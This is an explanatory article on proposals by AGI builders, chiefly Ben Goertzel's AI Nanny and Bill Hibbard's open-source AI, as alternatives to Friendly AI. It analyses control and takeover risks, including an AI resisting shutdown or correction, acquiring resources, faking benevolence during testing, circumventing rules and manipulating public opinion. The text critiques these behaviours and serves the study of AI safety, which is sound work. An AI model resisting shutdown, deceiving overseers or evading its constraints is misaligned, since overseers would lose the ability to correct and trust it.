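# Alternatives to Friendly AI proposed by AGI builders: the AI Nanny, open source, transparency, many AGIs and the global brain

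## What Friendly AI was and why some AGI builders looked for alternatives

Friendly AI is a research programme that aims to design an artificial intelligence whose goals benefit humans and continue to do so as the system rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, introduced the term in 2001. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, made the programme its main answer to the dangers of advanced AI. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Around 2010, several people trying to build such AI, especially the American researcher Ben Goertzel, doubted that anyone could prove a system friendly before switching it on. They wanted to keep building, and proposed to lower the risk through arrangements around the machine: who builds it, who can watch it, what else exists beside it, and how fast it may grow.

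### AGI, self-improvement and takeoff

The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a human, or wider. Researchers call a chess program narrow AI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use the same division in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI. But they warn that the real boundary may be less clean, which matters a good deal to anyone writing a law about AGI.

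An AGI that can do most intellectual work can do AI research, including research on itself. It might read its own source code, find a better algorithm, install it, and become slightly better at finding the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and named the result an intelligence explosion.

A hard takeoff is a rise from human-level to overwhelming AI power that is too fast for people to respond to. A soft takeoff is slow enough that they can respond. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a hard takeoff as taking days or hours. Goertzel (2002), in an early essay on the morality of AI, reported guesses ranging from minutes to years. He pointed out that nobody could estimate the exponent of the growth curve or rule out an unforeseen ceiling.

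The Singularity Institute leaned towards expecting AI to improve itself quickly. In the institute's short position statement, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easy improvements come first and later ones yield less. The group still expected quick progress, partly because they saw software as the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. This is a good argument for a fast start, but it doesn't settle how soon diminishing returns would set in, and they admitted that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate.

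### What Friendly AI promised

Much of the worry rests on Omohundro's (2008) argument that a goal-driven robot, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because a machine that is off achieves nothing and extra resources help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore feared indifference rather than malice, since a powerful AI might have other uses for the energy that keeps people alive. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending, in which case good behaviour during testing would prove little.

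Their remedy was AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable as it improves itself. They hoped to guarantee what the AI tries to do, not what actually happens. They illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the machine might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but not that it would win. Code runs on chips that behave almost perfectly predictably, so Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees about an AI's motives might be possible, even across a million successive changes to its own code.

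They also thought that an AI would tend to preserve most goals it might have. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Likewise, an AI that correctly foresees the effect of a rewrite should reject one that corrupts its goals. On this view, the hard part is finding, among the enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be friendly in the first place. They thought human values were too complicated to type in as a list of commandments, so the AI might have to learn them by observing people and asking questions.

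The Friendly AI programme seeks Friendliness, which means that an AI reliably acts for human benefit. An AI could in principle be Friendly even if nobody followed Yudkowsky's method, and the builders' proposals depend on that possibility. But in 2001 Yudkowsky set two conditions that many of these proposals don't meet. The first is that a solution must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions fail in the long term. The second is that a cautious designer should assume nobody can forcibly constrain the AI. Plans that rely on human watchers or rival AIs conflict with the second condition because they depend on outside constraint.

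### The builders' objection

Goertzel endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but by May 2002 he thought he had found a flaw in Yudkowsky's design. The design makes being good to humans the AI's top goal and derives every other goal from it, even staying alive. Goertzel believed that minds naturally organise themselves with their most abstract concepts at the top, and concern for one particular species is not very abstract. He therefore thought that an AI that modified itself would soon overturn Yudkowsky's hierarchy, though he conceded that his theory of mind was only a hypothesis. Nobody could calculate the odds of this happening, but Yudkowsky guessed that they were fairly low and Goertzel that they were extremely high.

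The two sides worked together for a time anyway. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's software. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The partnership faded after the Institute changed leadership and decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that by October of that year the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work, which their view of the danger gave them a reason to avoid.

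That blog post is the clearest record of why a builder would want an alternative. Readers influenced by the Institute had been telling Goertzel that creating an AGI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped his project would fail. He used the name "Scary Idea" for their belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but disputed that such progress was highly likely to do so.

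Goertzel found no clear written argument for the Scary Idea, so he reconstructed one. In his reconstruction, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI that starts with roughly human values may soon drift away from them. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI passes a certain level, and unless the AGI was provably friendly at the start, the result will probably be a system with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel found the point about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed throughout history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.

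Goertzel's alternative depends on that gradual development. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs (artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot maids), study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on, to pause, or to build an AGI that would watch over the rest. He acknowledged that anyone who expects a hard takeoff from early systems will see the experiments as the danger. He did not address the Institute's other worry, that an unsafe AI might fake benevolence, which would limit how much researchers could learn from a well-behaved artificial toddler. He was more afraid that malicious people might get hold of early AGIs and use them for destruction.

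### No guarantee and no ban

Goertzel turned this outlook into a programme with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente who also worked on OpenCog. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) starts from two premises that the builders' proposals share: nobody can guarantee friendliness, and governments will not ban AGI.

Goertzel and Pitt give three reasons for thinking that friendliness can't be guaranteed. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise morality. If the proof depended on the AI's physical surroundings, it would need a formal description of those too, but physics still lacks a complete and consistent theory. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they would love to be proven wrong, and aimed more modestly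 to make a friendly AGI significantly more likely than not.

If a guarantee is impossible, the obvious fallback is to forbid the technology. They discuss this option at greater length, and divide the future into the periods before and after what they call an AGI Sputnik moment, named after the Soviet satellite that startled the world in 1957. The moment would be an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful, human-level AGI is a realistic prospect in the short to medium term and no longer science fiction.

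After a Sputnik moment, Goertzel and Pitt argue, some countries might ban AGI out of fear, but others would press ahead for the benefits. Diplomacy is slower than technology during a breakthrough, so the countries still building AGI would pull further ahead while politicians negotiated. A ban would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because weapons tests leave physical traces that other countries can detect from afar, and an AI project might not. If many countries broke the ban, it could do harm by moving the work from cooperating developed nations to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt allow that the world might have time to set up treaties if severe technical bottlenecks stalled progress after the Sputnik moment.

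Goertzel and Pitt think a ban before the Sputnik moment is just as unlikely. Early AGI technology would make people richer and improve their lives, as narrow AI already does, and any country that held back would encourage others to speed up. A government would also have to define what it was banning, and they ask how intelligent a search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before the law forbade it. They doubt that any state would force people back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997 on the grounds that language processing is a step towards AGI, or that it could stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better learning algorithm.

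Experts could not draw the line between AGI and narrow AI either. A workshop of about a dozen AGI researchers, convened largely to devise tests of progress towards AGI, reached no definitive conclusions. OpenCog shows the difficulty, because it aims at general intelligence but its learning modules also work as narrow AI. Goertzel and Pitt found one technology that governments had slowed, nuclear power, but they argue that it differs from AGI in every way that matters. Its economic benefit is relatively modest, it belongs to a single industry, it is clear what the rules forbid, and the risks are immediate.

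The argument about rival nations seems stronger than the one about definitions. A law could not easily rely on the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but a government could restrict something measurable, such as the computing power used to train one system. Goertzel and Pitt do not consider such a rule. Their case is against prohibition, so it leaves room for lighter regulation, though they worry that regulation might drive the work abroad or underground. The forecast still holds in October 2026, since no major government has banned AGI research. That does not show that a ban would be unworkable, because no government has yet tried to enforce one.

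The AGI builders and the Singularity Institute both expected someone to build AGI. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that if society outlawed AI research, the most advanced project would more likely belong to a fringe group or a rogue state. In 2010 he and colleagues wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. The Institute concluded that researchers should work out friendliness first. Goertzel thought friendliness could not be guaranteed, so he concluded that the builders should improve the odds by whatever other means they could find.

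### Structural proposals and the people behind them

Most of those means are structural proposals, which aim to lower AGI risk through the arrangements around an AGI (openness, oversight, other AGIs, delay) rather than through a proof about its goals. For example, publishing an AGI's source code proves nothing about its goals, but it makes outsiders more likely to find, in time, a dangerous flaw that its makers missed. Many structural proposals limit what an AGI can do (capability control), though some also try to shape its goals (motivation selection).

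Goertzel and Pitt were building an AGI while they wrote, so they had an obvious stake in concluding that building should continue. Others contributed ideas without running a project like OpenCog. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had advocated government regulation of AI in a 2002 book, and in 2008 he published *Open source AI* in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI. Omohundro's paper on the drives of goal-seeking machines appeared in the same volume. In a February 2009 talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, he discussed a possible remedy, a population of roughly equal AGIs that could keep one another in check. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, had the least in common with the builders. He studied the global brain, the network of people, computers and stored knowledge regarded as one thinking system, and according to Goertzel and Pitt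 he considered the engineering of AGI a side issue at best.

Goertzel drew on all of them. He published his post on the Scary Idea in October 2010 and the paper with Pitt in February 2012. His article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, argues for the AI Nanny, a mildly superhuman AGI that would police dangerous technology for a limited time and then hand over control.

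## The AI Nanny

The AI Nanny is the most drastic of the builders' proposals, and its inventor disliked it. Goertzel (2011) wrote in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that he hated bosses and bureaucracies and had come to the idea "gradually and reluctantly". The article appeared that September in *H+ Magazine*, a futurist publication.

Goertzel wanted to delay the Singularity, the futurists' name for the point when machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. He thought nobody yet knew how to make it go well, and that AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology were all becoming more dangerous. He chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

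### The design

Goertzel describes the AI Nanny's general intelligence as "somewhat above the human level", then suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. He relies on this large gap when he answers a critic who asked how the AI Nanny would notice someone building a machine smarter than itself. He compares the AI Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. But chimps can't check their supervisor's reasoning, so the same comparison suggests that people would struggle to audit the AI Nanny.

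The machine would connect to surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and buildings. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel lists seven built-in mandates and inhibitions:

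- a strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence
- a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
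- a strong inhibition against any act whose result a strong majority of people would oppose, had they known of the act beforehand
- a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel offered this as a sketch of a class of systems, not a specification, and called the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved when the 200 years ended, people could launch the AI Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. If someone solved them after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180, which he thought tolerable because nobody would be dying in the meantime.

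Some of the mandates conflict. The successor only has to be more intelligent, not friendly, so an AI Nanny that followed its instructions literally could hand control of the world to a dangerous machine in year 200. A more intelligent AI is also the clearest example of a technology that could threaten the AI Nanny's control, yet researchers would have to work towards one during those 200 years. Goertzel doesn't explain how the AI Nanny would decide which research to protect and which to stop. Better wording might fix both problems, but the designers would have to find it before switching the machine on.

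### The argument for building one

Goertzel gives five premises:

1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology, even if one wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans become less able to monitor it worldwide and to forestall disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high probability of launching a positive Singularity.
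5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

The last premise is a value judgement. The other four are empirical, and Goertzel considered them likely but not certain. If technology can't be stopped and its misuse keeps getting easier, someone has to watch for misuse. Humans are losing the ability to do this, so a machine more capable than they are has to do it. An AI Nanny can come first because it is easier to build than a system that could safely launch the Singularity, and it should be temporary because permanent restraint is undesirable. Goertzel concluded that trying to build one was probably a good idea, but he treated whether anyone could succeed as a separate question.

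To show how easy destruction might become, Goertzel asked what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do for a terrorist group, then and a couple of decades later. He doubted that gentler remedies would be enough. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up selected dangerous technologies and keeping the rest. Goertzel thought government agencies were too slow to enforce this without something like an AI Nanny. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more, but Goertzel expected China and Russia to treat American restraint as an opportunity.

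The Singularity Institute accepted some of this. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (January 2012) by listing points on which he and Goertzel agreed, including that powerful technologies can destroy humanity and that people are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

The argument has a gap, however, because the AI Nanny must not only be easier to build than Friendly AI but also arrive before someone builds a dangerous AGI with no such restrictions. A commenter on Goertzel's article raised this problem, predicting that several competing AGIs would emerge at about the same time and that the AI Nanny might not be the most powerful. A reckless competitor needs only an AGI, while an AI Nanny also needs a surveillance network, an army of robots and a carefully chosen set of goals. Goertzel thought that a determined effort, which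 he compared to the Manhattan Project, could produce an AI Nanny in a couple of decades, but his argument includes no premise that it would be built first.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be "motivational defeaters", meaning that humanity or human-level AI might abandon the effort to create dramatically superhuman AGI. Goertzel's 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presented the AI Nanny as one plausible way for that to happen, since people might come to want one as protection against destructive technologies.

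The paper therefore adds a forecast to the 2011 recommendation. It also allows for an AI Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever, which the 2011 article had ruled out as undesirable. The two positions are consistent, since Goertzel can predict something he wouldn't want. The wiki of LessWrong, a community site where many of the Institute's supporters wrote, lists a third possibility, a delay until predetermined conditions are met. That could avoid both the 180-year wait and the blind handover, but someone would have to define those conditions in terms the machine could check.

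### Specifying the goals

One critic whom Goertzel answers points out that nobody can specify the AI Nanny's goals precisely, and that the machine may eventually interpret imprecise goals in ways its makers never intended. Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". The AI Nanny's inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose illustrates the difficulty.

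Suppose the AI Nanny finds a laboratory close to creating a new microbe. Before deciding whether to lock out the staff and wipe their computers, it must predict the results of doing so. The microbe may or may not be dangerous, the researchers may start again elsewhere, and the work might have led to a cure for malaria. The AI Nanny must also determine how far into the future to predict, because the loss of a cure would affect people for generations.

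The AI Nanny must then predict opinions that nobody yet holds. A survey would be useless because almost no one has heard of the laboratory. The inhibition depends on what people would think if they knew about the action, so the AI Nanny has to decide how much they would know. Suppose 30 per cent of people would oppose the raid if they heard only about the danger of a pandemic, but 75 per cent would oppose it if they also heard about the cure. The inhibition would then apply only if the AI Nanny assumed that people knew about the cure. Giving people all the information wouldn't settle the matter, because they might be unable to follow the full forecast of a machine as far above them as they are above apes.

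The designers also have to say how large a strong majority is, whether children count, and whether mild dislike counts as much as horror. With a two-thirds threshold, the inhibition would not stop the AI Nanny from doing something terrible to a tenth of humanity if everyone else was indifferent.

The machine could also change the opinions it is supposed to respect. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat a warning that a machine built to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might modify people's brains to give them easily satisfied desires. An AI Nanny could do something milder and persuade people in advance, so that opposition to its plans never reached the threshold. People might well object to that campaign if they knew about it, and the inhibition would then cover it too, but the machine would have to predict whether people would object to a subtler act.

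In Goertzel's favour, the inhibition is only a veto, so it doesn't require a complete theory of what is good. Many cases are easy; nearly everyone would oppose poisoning a city's water supply, for example. But the inhibition is harder to apply when people disagree or don't understand what is at stake, and a guardian of dangerous technology would face such cases all the time.

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* states one of the machine's goals in terms of humanity's "extrapolated desires", which recalls Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more. Goertzel considered Yudkowsky's plan to have an AI determine an integrated value system for humanity extremely speculative, but the inhibition he proposed for the AI Nanny also requires it to predict, to a limited extent, what people would want if they knew more.

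### Correcting a mistake

Goertzel's main safeguard against bad goals is the mandate that the AI Nanny be open-minded about whether it is misinterpreting its goals. He admitted that it might misinterpret that mandate too, and then stick to its errors.

The mandate also covers only mistakes of interpretation. Suppose that 50 years after the launch, people decide that 200 years was far too long. The AI Nanny has not misinterpreted anything, because its makers did tell it 200 years, and it has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. The critic who complained about imprecise goals also said that the machine wouldn't let its makers correct a mistake, but Goertzel answered only the part about misinterpretation. When another critic asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo, Goertzel answered only "Oops."

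He made a serious argument that people should compare the AI Nanny with the alternatives, not with perfect safety. He also thought it important to observe how the machine behaved before giving it too much power. A trial would catch some errors, but it would reveal less about an AI that was faking benevolence.

The importance of being able to reverse an AI Nanny depends on how bad the alternatives are. An irreversible gamble may be worth taking if unrestrained technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation. If the danger is moderate, the ability to change course is very valuable, and governments would keep it if they relied on treaties and regulation instead. Goertzel thought the outcome was radically uncertain, which is a weaker reason for an irreversible step than near-certain disaster.

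### Who would build it

Another critic suspected that the builders would secretly program the AI Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that the developers would have good reason not to create a secret password, because people who suspected one existed might capture and torture them to get it. This deterrent works only while outsiders can reach the developers, and a machine that controlled the world's robots could protect them from capture. Goertzel also suggested, more practically, that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely.

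An AI Nanny also raises the question of what right anyone would have to install it. Goertzel agreed that it would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He found both conceivable and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw the risks.

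*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) examines how a plan that makes one AI safe could protect the whole world, and describes serious obstacles. If an American AI had to stop China from building another, its actions might count as an act of war under international law. China might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, to prevent anyone from finishing such an AI. Even the intention to build one could attract the attention of foreign and domestic secret services.

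They also thought that a world government was unlikely to appear peacefully under current conditions. They could imagine one forming after a disaster, such as a computer virus using narrow AI that devastated infrastructure, or a self-improving AI that failed spectacularly. Frightened countries might then give up their sovereignty to the United Nations in order to create an AI Nanny. Nobody can carry out this plan deliberately, because it depends on a disaster large enough to unite the world but small enough to survive.

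The cooperative route is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's case against relinquishment. He rejected a voluntary halt because the great powers wouldn't follow one another's example, but the same powers would have to agree to give a machine authority over them. If they could agree to that, they could presumably agree to restrict dangerous research. Goertzel's best answer is that even if humans signed such an agreement, they couldn't enforce it because they can't monitor every laboratory, whereas the AI Nanny could.

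### The drive to acquire power

Some critics expected the AI Nanny to become a dictator. Goertzel replied that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a law about all intelligent systems. A machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace those goals with selfish ones.

Goertzel considered Omohundro's paper an instant classic but described its arguments as mainly evolutionary. He thought they applied to an AI competing for survival against others of roughly equal intelligence and power, and that the AI Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone got past its defences or it encountered alien minds. This doesn't answer Omohundro's argument that machines would acquire resources and resist being turned off because doing so helps them achieve the goals they already have.

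Competition plays a part in the argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that an agent that violates certain axioms of rational behaviour has weaknesses that other agents can exploit, so it has a reason to become more rational. That point has little force if there are no strong rivals. But even a machine that was alone in the world would still have reason to seek extra resources and to stay switched on.

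Goertzel and Muehlhauser resumed their dispute in April 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. Muehlhauser said he had never thought the argument required a population of competing AGIs. He preferred the version in the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental values would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

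Goertzel accepted the first claim but not the inference. He thought the inference assumed that something like natural selection would create the agents, when engineers might design them carefully instead. Muehlhauser answered that planning was enough, because an intelligent system works out how to achieve its goals rather than just following fixed rules, and so will notice when resources or self-protection would help. If its makers add a rule against acquiring resources, he argued, a superhuman AGI will see that it could do better by getting around the rule. Goertzel replied that a "wide range" of goals was not the same as nearly all feasible goals, so Bostrom's claim revealed little about the particular AGIs that people would build.

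Goertzel is right that something useful for many goals isn't necessarily useful for a particular one. But the AI Nanny is a poor example for his argument. He designed it to calculate which actions best achieve its goals, so it is the kind of planner Muehlhauser described. Its goals also require it to stay in control for up to 200 years and to stop any technology that threatens its work. Resisting an early shutdown would directly serve those goals, whether or not most other AIs would do the same.

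Goertzel's views on goals were also in tension. In 2011 he saw no reason for the AI Nanny to change its goals. In the 2012 dialogue he said that if someone built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi, the real world would very likely subvert that goal and the machine would end up with a "less idiotic" one. He might reconcile the two views by saying that the AI Nanny would be only mildly superhuman and have sensible goals. The safety of the design would then depend on the machine continuing to find its goals sensible for 200 years.

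### The charge of domination

Even an AI Nanny that worked perfectly would strike some people as wrong. Another reader, commenting below Goertzel's article, argued that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression." This criticism applies even if nobody ever builds the machine, because any government that already wants to watch everyone could use the argument that people are too dangerous to govern themselves and need an all-seeing guardian.

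Goertzel anticipated the complaint that his plan was odious, and he agreed. He said that government is odious too, but that without it armed gangs would impose something worse. Stone Age people did not need government because there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government both necessary and possible, and he thought the same would be true of the AI Nanny. He asked objectors to propose a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

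The comparison with government is a reasonable defence of coercion, but it leaves out that many people tolerate government because they can vote it out or overthrow it. They could do neither to the AI Nanny. The inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose gives people some protection, but the machine itself would judge what the majority would oppose.

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel observed that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's work takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was explaining why the Institute would fail to halt AGI research. The observation is also a problem for the AI Nanny, which would have to stop other people's work all over the world, because Goertzel claimed only that his premises were likely.

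### Whether it is easier than Friendly AI

If an AI Nanny is as hard to make safe as a Friendly AI, there is little reason to build it first. Goertzel discussed this with Michael Anissimov in an interview that *H+ Magazine* published in April 2011, several months before the article. Danaylov (2010), in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, introduced Anissimov as the Singularity Institute's media director. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* thought each man had made a good point. Anissimov had challenged Goertzel's claim to be sure he could design a properly functioning AI Nanny, and Goertzel had pointed out that an AI Nanny would probably take less understanding to build than a Friendly AI whose goals stay stable as it modifies itself.

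Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon made the Institute's objection in a 2012 paper. As LessWrong summarises it, they claimed that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. Turchin and colleagues similarly report the objection that its builders would have to solve almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

To meet Goertzel's own list of requirements, the designers must express what people care about in a form the machine can use and make sure that it adopts those goals. They must also keep the goals fixed while it learns about the world for 200 years, and ensure that it accepts correction and gives up power on time. Limiting its intelligence doesn't remove any of these tasks, and errors could still be serious because the machine would control the world's robots from the start.

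In September 2011, Goertzel had answered the stronger claim that an AI Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AGI that stayed friendly. He found this "wholly implausible". Keeping goals intact through radical self-modification, he argued, raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and solving them would expose engineering problems that nobody can yet foresee. Creating something massively more intelligent than oneself also involves a huge uncertainty that is probably impossible to eliminate. The AI Nanny avoids these problems because it keeps its goals and doesn't rapidly increase its own intelligence. He called building one "merely" a very difficult, very large science and engineering problem.

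This is a good reply to the claim that the AI Nanny is harder, but Muehlhauser and Salamon did not need to claim that much. An AI Nanny could be easier to build than a Friendly AI and still require solutions to most of the same problems. They disagree with Goertzel about where the main difficulty lies. If it lies in preserving goals as the AI repeatedly rewrites itself, the AI Nanny avoids most of it. But Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued in 2010 that an AI would tend to preserve its goals anyway, and that the hard part was giving it the right ones. On their view, the builders of an AI Nanny would still face the hard part.

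Goertzel also thought that the difficulty of turning an AGI into an AI Nanny would depend on the AGI's design. He expected few problems with OpenCog or similar designs such as MicroPsi and LIDA, because they are flexible and represent their goals explicitly. He conceded that it might be harder with an AGI that closely imitated the human brain, if its designers poorly understood how it represented things. He expected advanced AGI to come from explicit designs like his own. So far the evidence is against him, since the leading AI systems of October 2026 are large neural networks whose developers shape their behaviour through training and only partly understand their inner workings.

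In *The biggest A.I. risks*, a talk for the website Big Think, Goertzel says that it would be insane to think people could rigorously control something even ten times more intelligent than they are. If the gap in intelligence between the AI Nanny and humans is as large as the gap between humans and apes, his warning would seem to apply to the AI Nanny too.

Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny would be stronger if the machine did less. An AI that only had to prevent a few kinds of catastrophe wouldn't need a description of the best future. His must also abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which gives it far more ways to go wrong.

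### Later versions of the idea

In 2019, Turchin and colleagues described four levels of AI Nanny, three of them less intelligent than Goertzel's. The simplest is a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. A more capable version would be a neural network built by a large international project, relying more on stored knowledge and data than on flexible reasoning. They also considered a network of narrow AIs that would act as police. The most intelligent level is Goertzel's machine, which they thought would raise the same control problems as any other strong AI. A weaker system might be able to control research while remaining under human control.

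They suggested building the AI Nanny from many opaque neural-network modules, so that it couldn't easily improve itself, and making it too large to escape onto the internet. Goertzel wanted nearly the opposite, a design its makers understood well enough to give it explicit goals. Opacity may hinder the machine from redesigning itself, but it also makes it harder for people to check what the machine is trying to do.

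Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without starting from AGI. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if a discovery made nuclear weapons as easy to build as a kitchen appliance, a few people out of billions would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Goertzel's premise that destruction keeps getting easier. Bostrom argued that a world with such technologies might need extremely effective policing and stronger global governance to survive. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI sorted the recordings and human officers decided when to intervene. He recognised that a tyrant could misuse this system, and he presented it as something that might become necessary, not as a policy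 to adopt now.

Goertzel moved away from delay. Shapira introduces him as making the case for "decentralized acceleration" in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recorded debate between the two.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* also seeks to slow AI down, but with humans managing the delay instead of an AI Nanny. This avoids the problem of building a safe guardian and leaves people free to change their minds. But it relies on people agreeing to hold back and noticing when someone cheats, and Goertzel thought humans could do neither.

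## Open-source development as a safeguard

Software is open source when anyone may read, change and reuse its human-readable code, as with the Linux operating system. Goertzel thought that an open project would make it harder for the AI Nanny's builders to hide an override, and the same reasoning applies to any AGI. Publishing the code would also stop a small group from keeping the technology to itself.

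### Hibbard's case for openness and regulation

Hibbard had made the argument in *Open Source AI* in 2008, mainly on political grounds. He expected superintelligent machines to do every job better than people, which under existing laws would enrich the machines' owners and leave almost everyone else without an income. People would also buy artificial extensions for their brains, so intelligence would come to depend on wealth. Those who couldn't pay might not even understand the language that the cleverest humans and machines used to discuss politics. He therefore wanted to guard against a small group using AI to take dictatorial control, as well as against AI turning on humanity.

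Hibbard based his remedy on the way societies limit corruption, which is by insisting on seeing what their representatives do. Politicians represent citizens and company directors represent shareholders, but either may serve themselves instead. Hibbard argued that anyone who designs or finances a superhuman AI represents all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and will face intense temptation. He wanted the law to recognise this role and to require transparency, including an open-source design.

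Hibbard also thought that more readers would find more errors. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Hibbard thought this ruled out Yudkowsky's proof of friendly intentions too, because an AI's intentions exist in physical hardware. If no guarantee was possible, he thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible examine the design. Even if someone found a proof, outsiders would need to check it for mistakes and confirm that the design met its conditions.

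Hibbard did not expect openness to work without government. On his web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, which lists his writings, he says he wanted the 2006 Singularity Summit to include someone who favoured regulating AI but not banning it. The Singularity Institute insisted on strict constraints, but its leader had expressed contempt for politics, and in 2008 Hibbard asked how it expected anyone to enforce those constraints without the force of government. He thought open designs would help regulators because the public would trust a process that its own experts could inspect. Despite his criticism of the Institute, he became a research associate there in December 2012.

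Governments keep the designs of nuclear weapons secret, which arguably makes the world safer, but Hibbard thought AI was different. Weapons are useful only for killing, so the elites who control them would lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. An elite with a superintelligent AI would gain power by using it selfishly, and could also use it to stop anyone else from building one. This is the best part of his case, because secrecy about nuclear weapons hardly creates this danger.

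Hibbard's answer to the problem of malicious builders is weaker. He wanted competent, well-meaning people to build AI first and have their AIs stop the harmful ones. That requires time and an AI that stays friendly, which the open design was supposed to help them achieve. Hibbard expected gradual progress up to human level, then perhaps years or decades before an explosive increase in intelligence, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He thought democratic governments, which have the greatest resources, would win the race in that time using an open design. A human-level AI might need years to learn, but its owners could copy what it had learned to other machines much faster.

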